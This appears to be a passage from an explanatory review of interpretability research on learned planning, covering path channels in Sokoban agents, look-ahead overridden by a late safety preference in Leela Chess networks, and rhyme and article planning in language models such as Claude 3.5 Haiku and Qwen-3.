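| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | Same, random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though results varied widely between vectors. Disturbing the squares on the short route is probably sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The gap between the columns is therefore a better measure of the plan's own effect. This gap is large for walking paths and for boxes in the third layer, but fairly small for boxes in the first. In examples from Bush and colleagues, the intervention also changed the decoded plan well beyond the altered squares, as if the network had planned the rest of the long route itself.

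The researchers also used interventions to help the agent. In 200 levels with a corridor like the one above, the agent failed every time unless it had extra time to think. When they wrote in the arrow that the agent would eventually have reached by planning back from the end of the corridor, it solved many of these levels immediately. This is perhaps the most convincing intervention, because it supplies a specific missing piece of the computation and produces the same behaviour as extra time.

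Handmade levels with exactly two routes are an easy case. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary levels from the hard set, where they had to edit the activations more precisely to get any effect. Changing the planned direction of a box worked 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. In many of the failures, the new move would have trapped the box, and the agent avoided it despite the edit. If the researchers stopped intervening partway through a bad plan, the agent usually made a better one and followed it.

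Changing the agent's own planned steps worked only 21% of the time, even by the more generous measure, compared with more than 90% in the handmade levels. Later work suggests that the network's plan for the agent's steps matters mainly when the agent is walking freely, and that the plan for the box determines where the agent goes while pushing it. This could explain the gap, because in Bush and colleagues' handmade levels the agent had to choose its path before it reached any boxes.

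### How the plans develop during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more accurate plan representations also gained more from five thinking steps. This fits the idea that the agent uses these representations to benefit from extra time, although an agent improving at everything would show some correlation anyway. In a more specific comparison, the copies whose plans improved most during these thinking steps also solved the most additional levels.

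The agents evidently learned to plan early and easily, whereas the small transformers that Xu and colleagues trained on branching maps often failed to learn. One likely reason is that Sokoban rewards partial progress. An agent gets a point for each box, some boxes start near a target, and planning one square further ahead lets the agent solve a few more levels. The variety of levels also seems to matter. Guez and colleagues found that agents trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than agents trained on many more. They suggest that a large set acts as a natural curriculum, in which easy levels prepare the agent for hard ones.

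The network's design probably helps too. A DRC agent uses the same weights on every square and at every tick, so once training produces weights that extend a route by one square, those weights can extend routes anywhere on the board.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights. They didn't need probes to read the plan, because individual channels, which they call path channels, already contained it. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels for boxes, for the agent or for several directions combined.

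An invented board shows how the parts work together. The agent is `@`, the box is `$`, the target is `o` and walls are `#`.

```
########
#@.....#
#.$..#.#
#..##..#
#....o.#
########
```

The box could reach the target by going right and then down, or down and then right. But a wall blocks the first route at the corner.

1. **Starting segments.** Weights that read the board activate the path channels around the box and the target. At the box, the channels for "right" and "down" both become active. Next to the target, "right" becomes active on the square to its left and "down" on the square above it, since a push from either square would put the box on the target.
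2. **Extension.** Other weights, the plan extension kernels, lengthen each segment one square at a time. Segments from the box grow forward, in the direction of the push. Segments from the target grow backward, toward squares the box might come from. The weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a segment usually turns only when it can't go on.
3. **Obstacles.** The segment going right from the box and the segment going up from the target both run into the wall on the corner, where the network produces negative values.
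4. **Pruning.** The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones. The negative values travel back along both segments and erase them.
5. **Connection.** The segment going down from the box reaches the bottom row, turns right and meets the segment that grew left from the target.
6. **Winner-takes-all.** At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another. On the box's square, "down" now belongs to a complete route while "right" has weakened, so "down" silences it.

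The finished plan for the box looks like this:

```
########
#@.....#
#.v..#.#
#.v##..#
#.>>>o.#
########
```

The network then computes the agent's steps. It copies the box's route into the agent's path channels, shifted by one square so that the agent stands behind the box, and extends a path from the agent to that position. Four more channels select the next step, and another four spread it across the board for the final layers to use. In this example, the agent steps right, pushes the box down twice, walks around to its left side and pushes it right three times.

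A single map of arrows would fail if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover about 10 to 50. Once the first box has passed, the second box's arrow moves from the long-term channel into the short-term one. Winner-takes-all applies only to the short-term channels, so it does not interfere with moves planned for later.

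### Tests of the algorithm

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by disrupting them. In one level, they forced the negative values at a wall to be positive. The network could no longer abandon the dead end and tried to connect its route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly collapsed next to a negative value. Reversing the sign prevented the collapse 85% of the time in long-term channels, but only 49% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. In another level, which had two equally good routes, they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

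They also measured how much the agent relies on its stored plans. At each step they erased the memory stored in a group of channels but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the reduction was still 41.3%. The medium levels are ones that a simpler network had repeatedly failed, so we would expect stored plans to matter most there, and the loss on ordinary levels might be much smaller.

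Interventions on the path channels changed the direction of a box 86% of the time, compared with 82.5% for interventions using probes. The difference was larger for the agent's own steps, at 53% compared with 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect behaviour.

Understanding the algorithm also allowed the researchers to repair it. A DRC agent's final layers accept only boards of the size it trained on, but a small probe that reads the next move can replace them. With the probe, the network could solve a 20-by-20 version of one level, but not a 30-by-30 or 40-by-40 version. The values in the path channels faded as the route got longer, so segments from the box and the target never met. Slightly strengthening the weights that maintain and extend the plan fixed this, and the network solved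 the 40-by-40 board. The paper's main text gives the multiplier as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a 40-by-40 run at 1.4 in which the plan got stuck in a loop. The repair is therefore somewhat fragile. Still, predicting which weights to change would be hard without a fairly accurate idea of what they do.

The main analysis covers one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points and found path channels and extension kernels in all four, and clear winner-takes-all weights in most. They identified the channels in these networks with an automatic method that only partly reproduced their labels for the original network, so the networks may differ in ways the method missed. In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern was in place after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

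Their account is also incomplete. It doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, and 21 channels have no clear meaning. Sometimes moving the agent by one square changes which route the network chooses, for no apparent reason.

### Whether this counts as search

The DRC agent meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning because it forms plans, acts on them, and changes them when they would fail. It is less clear whether it searches, and the researchers who know the network best have described it differently.

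In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. They had looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. The thinking time the agent needed for a level was also unrelated to how many positions A* would have examined. They thought the agent might instead use heuristics to improve a single plan. Bush and colleagues thought the agent's planning resembled a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with many segments growing in parallel.

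The path channels explain why both descriptions seemed plausible. The network represents alternative pieces of routes, not complete solutions to the level. Where pieces conflict, it compares them by the strength of their activations, so there may be no separate score for a whole plan that a probe could find. The 2024 comparison with A* is also a weak test, because A* examines positions one after another while the DRC agent extends routes all over the board at once.

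The network generates partial plans, discards those that hit obstacles and keeps the ones that connect. I would count that as a limited form of search in the narrow sense, though someone who requires a comparison of complete plans could reasonably disagree. In the broad sense, the network is a planner for one kind of problem, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it could plan for a goal other than getting boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. That claim also depends on whether the agent's activations represent an objective.

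The amount of search is modest. Extra time adds about 5% to the success rate on medium levels and then stops helping. Guez and colleagues also compared a version of their agent with a handwritten tree search guided by a small DRC network. On hard levels, the agent solved 80% in less than 48 minutes, while the tree search solved 94% but took 10 hours. These results best fit the middle view, in which a network relies on good heuristics and uses a small search where they aren't enough.

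### Other networks and another game

Sokoban and the DRC design suit each other unusually well. The game takes place on a grid, each push affects only neighbouring squares, and boxes and targets are obvious places to start and end a route. The network has a memory cell for every square and passes information between neighbours, so it can easily represent a route as a line of active squares, and researchers can easily guess where to look for one. Bush and colleagues chose which concepts to probe for, and they could have missed a planner that used less obvious ones.

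One variant of the agent had a single layer that ran nine times per move, and another had nine layers that each ran once. Both agents represented the two concepts, and interventions could steer both. However, the single-layer agent gained only 0.8% on medium levels from extra thinking time, compared with 5.3% for the nine-layer agent. So the plans don't depend on having three layers and three ticks.

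The ResNet results are more informative, because a ResNet has no memory and must do all its planning in a single forward pass. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box pushes became more accurate until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps until about the sixteenth, as if the network first planned where the boxes should go and then how to move them. Interventions worked best in the first block, even though the probes were less accurate there. The researchers examined four games in detail, and in two of them the network had a successful plan by the tenth block. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that recurrence isn't necessary for internal planning. They are weaker evidence about networks without a built-in map, since this ResNet also kept separate activations for every square.

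The evidence from a second game is much weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the concept they had used for the agent's steps in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. These squares tended to form connected paths, often toward a ghost the agent could already eat or toward a power pill, which lets it eat ghosts for a while. They weren't sure whether the network also stored the direction of each step in a local form, and they report no interventions for this game. A shorter horizon would make sense here because the ghosts move partly in response to the player, so a route planned to the end of the game would soon be out of date.

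## Look-ahead in chess networks, and what overrides it

The Sokoban agents learned to plan from reward alone, whereas the best-studied chess network, from the engine Leela Chess Zero, was trained on the results of a tree search. The network represents some of its own future moves and uses them to choose its current move. In thousands of positions, though, its earlier layers find the winning move and its last layers discard it.

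### Learning from the results of a search

Leela's network resembles AlphaZero's. Its policy head assigns each move a probability, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Most of the research concerns one version, a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela plays against itself, running a search like AlphaZero's before each move. Training then adjusts the policy head's probabilities to match each move's share of the search's visits, and adjusts the value head to predict the game's result.

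If $N_a$ is the number of visits to move $a$ and $\pi_a$ is the probability the network gives it in a single pass, training minimizes

$$-\sum_a \frac{N_a}{\sum_b N_b}\,\log \pi_a$$

For example, if the search made 600 of its 800 visits to a knight move, the network should give that move a probability of 75%.

Look-ahead inside this network therefore shows what a network can learn from a search, but it does not show that search would arise without such training. Leela's network still had no search procedure to copy, because the visit counts record which moves the search favoured and not which positions it examined. The network had to develop its own method of reaching similar answers in 15 layers, and that method could have consisted entirely of heuristics.

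Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that building a search into a system reduces the benefit of learning one. Leela's network learned to look ahead even though Leela has a handwritten search. This is probably because training compares the search's result with the network's output *before* any search. The handwritten search only sets the target, so it can't reduce the network's error. As the network improves, so does the search it guides, which keeps the target better than what the network can produce in one pass. Leela doesn't test the suggestion for systems that train only on how well the network and the search perform together. The suggestion is more plausible for those systems, because the search could do some of the computation for the network.

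Training a network to match a search also differs slightly from training it to play well without one. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that the search's visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move for a player that can't search. The training games are also played with search, so they contain different positions from the ones the network would reach by itself.

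### Choosing puzzles that heuristics can't solve

Look-ahead is easiest to detect in positions where a player needs it. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of them at most 10%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation would be fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

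In this research, a "move" is one player's turn, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

### Three lines of evidence

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the weak network's output. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square in one layer from the run on the changed board into the run on the original. They measured how much this reduced the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gave that move.

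In layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also measured the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. It averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's square mattered most near the end.

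The second experiment traced how information gets from the third move to the first. Squares in a transformer exchange information through attention heads, each of which has a 64-by-64 table of weights that determine how much each square receives from the others. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often sends information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

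Other heads seem to work out what the third move would accomplish. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

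In the third experiment, a probe predicted the third move from the network's activations. Given the first move's square $t_1$, it computed a score for every square $y$:

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c$$

Here $h_y$ contains the activations for square $y$, and the probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. The formula imitates the way an attention head compares two squares. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was the third move's square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself.

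Together, the three experiments are strong evidence of look-ahead, but for an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The figure for the original puzzles was 47%. Most of the effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square, and in those puzzles the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

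Looking three moves ahead requires considering the opponent's reply, yet patching the reply's square had little effect when it differed from the other squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these positions for patching to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse. They studied only one line of play per position and don't claim to have found search, which they take to require comparing several lines.

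### Further ahead, and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. The network's choice often depended on the square of the fifth move, the player's third turn. The seventh move seemed close to the limit of its look-ahead, since a probe predicted that move's square poorly, though still better than a probe on a random network did.

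How much a future move mattered depended on the pattern of captures. The fifth move's square had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved, and almost none when the fifth move was a recapture. The third move followed the same pattern. The attention head L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. A shared mechanism is more compact than a separate rule for each distance, but it still works only for certain patterns.

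Cruz then looked for signs that the network considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which it was roughly evenly divided between two good first moves. Suppose it is choosing between a knight move that prepares a rook check and a bishop move that prepares a queen capture. Disturbing the square of the queen capture often makes the network more likely to play the knight move. When both lines had the right pattern of captures, L12H12 carried information back along each line separately.

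This is the best evidence that Leela's network does some search in the narrow sense, because its choice between two candidates depends on what each would lead to. The architecture builds in the comparison, since the policy head scores every legal move and converts the scores into probabilities, but training made a move's score depend on later moves. However, Cruz chose positions with two strong candidates, so the result doesn't show how many lines the network follows in an ordinary position. Cruz also could not determine whether the behaviour was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

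A different method gives some evidence that BT4, a newer Leela network, processes candidate moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into many small features and found the 100 that most influenced each of its two preferred moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features, and 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Some separation would be expected even without search, because Leela computes each move's score from the activations at the move's starting and landing squares.

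### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the network plays the move that look-ahead supports. They used the logit lens, which shows what the network would output if the remaining layers added nothing. The network's playing rating rises from 993 after layer 5 to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the end, so the final layers improve its play overall.

In some puzzles, however, the network ranks the right move first in an earlier layer but not in its output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each later move in the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles,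 and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

To check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier experiments and again found evidence of it. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and removing the single weight in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The patching test detected look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles where the test could be applied cleanly.

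Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the solution, since those layers tend to favour aggressive moves and might have found some sacrifices by heuristics alone. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was still the first choice after layer 13. Removing the weight in L12H12 displaced the right move in 29.9% of them. Removing a similar weight in another head as well raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they removed one other prominent weight from each head. These figures are lower bounds because information can travel by other routes, and they don't show how many of the remaining solutions came from heuristics.

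### A late preference for safety

The replacement moves suggested that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used the handwritten scores for features such as king safety and threats in Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a score on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

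Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the score if the player plays $m$. Early and middle layers put more weight on threatening the opponent and exposing their king. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers tested whether this preference causes the network to abandon solutions. They calculated a direction in the activations that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it after layer 13. They chose the layer and strength on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, where steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, and failed 129 that it had previously solved. With the same settings, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

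This shows that a preference for safety can decide the outcome, but the 71.7% may overstate how often it was the cause. Steering also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that the network had never solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Nearly all the forgotten solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general push toward aggression would help with many of them.

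Two further results support the original explanation. Steering against safety-related concepts generally worked better than Sandmann and colleagues would have predicted from how well those concepts identify captures, checks and sacrifices. They also steered the network as early as layer 2, and in the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, about three quarters of the improvement in the right move's log odds still appeared in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mostly by weakening the late override rather than by helping the network find a better solution.

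Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in BT4, though only in one position. White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly prefers a different capture. When the researchers suppressed a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. That pawn is irrelevant to the checkmate, and they think its presence led the network to give too much weight to defence. This explanation is less certain than the large first effect suggests, because intervening on its later steps changed the move probabilities by less than four percentage points.

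### What training would have asked for

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network had learned from Leela's search to avoid these sacrifices. They ran the search on every puzzle with the settings that had produced the network's training data. In the forgotten puzzles, the resulting target put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move.

| Measure | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
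|---|---|---|
| Training target's weight on the right move, mean | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Probability of the right move after layer 13, median | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Probability of the right move in the output, median | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Puzzles where layer 13 is closer to the target than the output is | 7.3% | 77.5% |
| Value head's chance of winning before the move, mean | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Value head's chance of winning after the right move, mean | 88.6% | 75.6% |

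The base objective therefore favoured the right move. These exact positions probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have applied a usually helpful preference to cases where it doesn't help. The final layer brings the policy closer to the target in nearly all the solved puzzles, which would explain why training kept it.

The full engine recovers most of the lost solutions. It finds the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it can examine 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it can examine 800. The handwritten search thus makes the finished engine less dependent on the network's own look-ahead, even though the same kind of search promoted that look-ahead during training.

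### A mixture of look-ahead and heuristics

Leela does look ahead, and this affects its choices but doesn't always determine the move. This fits a mixture of heuristics and a small search better than a single optimizer that evaluates candidates and plays the best one. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's own value head scores the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose, so a program that tried both moves and compared the scores would almost always pick the right one. The network can't do this reliably in one pass, and its value head usually fails to score the position as winning before either move is played.

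The network could still be an optimizer that searches with a poor evaluation, since a search that overrated safety would also find sacrifices and then reject them. The location of the override is some evidence against this. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move remains the first choice until the last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. That step can't look further ahead across the board, so the change looks more like a general adjustment than the result of examining the line more deeply. But the step could still be applying an evaluation to information that earlier layers had gathered. Sandmann and colleagues can't rule this out because they don't have a detailed account of how the network implements its preference for safety.

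The preference for safety may also do more good than harm in ordinary games. Miłosz and colleagues trained a stronger Leela network further on puzzles alone. It became much better at tactics but lost roughly 260 rating points in play. Training it on games against itself, while keeping its move choices close to the original ones, raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% without weakening its play. In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, the solution was already its second choice.

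Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran their causal tests on only one. All of these networks learned from the same kind of search, so it is unclear whether networks with a different design or training would override their look-ahead in the same way. For Leela at least, finding a look-ahead mechanism is not enough to predict the network's next move, and a wrong move is not good evidence that it failed to look ahead.

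## How far ahead language models plan before they write

Researchers have found language models that represent a word before they write it and choose earlier words to fit. These models start out training on next-token prediction, which does not seem to need the anticipation that chess and Sokoban reward. The model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. To write, it produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats. How often models plan a word in advance depends heavily on the model and the task, and the known examples rarely reach further than the end of the next line.

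### Why next-word prediction could reward planning

People plan some of what they write, so the early parts of a sentence often contain clues to the later parts. A model that can guess what is coming will predict the early parts better.

The English article is a simple case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the writer has "accountant" in mind and "a" if the writer has "bookkeeper" in mind. If an article followed by a noun comes next, the best estimate for "an" is

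$$P(\text{an}) = \sum_{w \in V} P(w)$$

where $V$ is the set of nouns that take "an" and $P(w)$ is the probability that the writer will use noun $w$. A model that is 80% sure of "accountant" should therefore give "an" a probability of at least 80%. A model that ignored the noun could go only by how common the two articles are.

The example comes from Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, whose set of 458 nouns includes 105 that take "an". A model that predicted each article from this proportion alone would have about 0.78 bits of uncertainty, and anticipating the noun can't remove more than that. The benefit is small and occasional, so a model with limited capacity might learn many other things first.

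In a rhyming couplet, the constraint is further away, at the last word of the second line, which has to rhyme with the first line and make sense. A writer who waits until then to look for a rhyme may find that none fits the sentence. Someone predicting the line will do better by guessing the rhyme early.

However, initial training penalizes a model only slightly for failing to plan, because the model always predicts the next word from the real text, not from its own output. If it gives "an" too low a probability, training penalizes that one prediction, but the model still sees "an" when it predicts the noun, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen, who take this point from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, since a bad early choice then affects everything after it.

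### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic researchers, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

To trace the computation, the researchers trained a second network to represent the model's activations as features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

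When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". It also changed the words before the rhyme, which was necessary because "like a starving habit" makes no sense. The researchers also traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, which activated other features that promote comparisons.

They could also insert a word. When they added a feature for "green" at the line break, the model ended the next line with "green", although this doesn't rhyme with "grab it". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "green" or "rabbit" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the same changes had an effect only at the line break.

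This is strong causal evidence for the poems where it applies, but the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan its rhymes or the method misses some plans. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other teams have looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### Planning for the next noun

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for "latent planning", or planning in a model's activations. The model's representation of a later word must cause it to write that word (forward planning) and to fit the preceding text to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and might need that representation to write "Austin" later. This would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital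 was.

One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on sentences where a small word depends on a later one. In the article task, the two smallest models always chose "a". When "an" was correct, the next two models chose it increasingly often as size increased, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose it more than 80% of the time.

In a second task, the model read a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left" and then had to choose between "is" and "are". Small models could do the subtraction, but often did not use the result in time to choose the right verb, so they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

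In the models that succeeded, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at writing "an". Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five greatly improved its accuracy, even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. The models seem to write "a" by default and to depend on the planned noun mainly when it requires "an", the rarer article.

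Noun features, such as the one for "accountant", seem to work largely through other features that select the article, rather than by directly promoting "an" because the two words tend to occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker.

The ability didn't carry over well to Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. Even the largest models chose "la" correctly no more than about 60% of the time, and the researchers found few features for the planned noun. Qwen-3 models are weaker in Spanish than in English, which may explain the difference. But if the models used a single general method for fitting words to a plan, it should have transferred more easily.

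### Rhymes in open models

The same Qwen-3 models planned much less when writing couplets. The largest produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly without preparing for it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the second line's ending has little influence on how the model starts that line. Near the end of the line, other features cause the model to retrieve the sound it has to match from the first line.

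The researchers then replaced the features for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each line and asked the model to fill it in, while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about as often from the original line as from the line it had written under steering, so the new wording did not seem to lead toward the new rhyme.

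Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated a model's average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, did the same for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

For example, given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

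Maar and colleagues then removed the first line, the steering and the final word, leaving only "Soaring above bathed in a golden". If the model still supplies a word like "light", the earlier words must have led up to it. All 23 models recovered the intended rhyme more often than chance when completing their own unsteered lines. In most models, the rate was about as high for lines written under steering. The topic of the first line can't easily explain this similar rate, since the steered lines followed first lines with a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

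The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word. The steering could have produced the new rhyme whatever the preceding words were, hiding a modest contribution from them. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, but their test only required the model to beat chance. A model could do that without planning the whole line if just the last two or three words before the rhyme set it up.

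Some evidence suggests that models often start preparing late. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information. Copying the heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect word choice mainly near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen also found Qwen-3 features that prepare for short phrases such as "in the night". When they tried these features on ordinary prose, even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

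A model can also write a good rhyme without planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected its output only at the last word. The researchers found that sound and theme together determined the rhyme at that point. Anthropic's researchers had expected Haiku to improvise in this way.

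The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, so it needed to write the index "1" later in the line of code. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to it. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. They could classify 24 of 60 programming tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no clear rule for which method the model would use.

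### Information that a model has but does not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows most clearly the gap between representing a rhyme and using it. The study compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Linear probes on the activations at the line break predicted the rhyming word, on average eight tokens away, much better than probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. The advantage of probing at the line break rather than at the first word of the next line grew with model size in all three families.

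Ma and Rui's next experiment complicates the earlier evidence that large models generally plan their rhymes at the line break. They copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. For instance, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear". When this worked, the model finished with a phrase such as "someone would appear". The table shows how often it worked when they replaced the activations in every layer.

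| Model | New rhyme after a change at the first line's last word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

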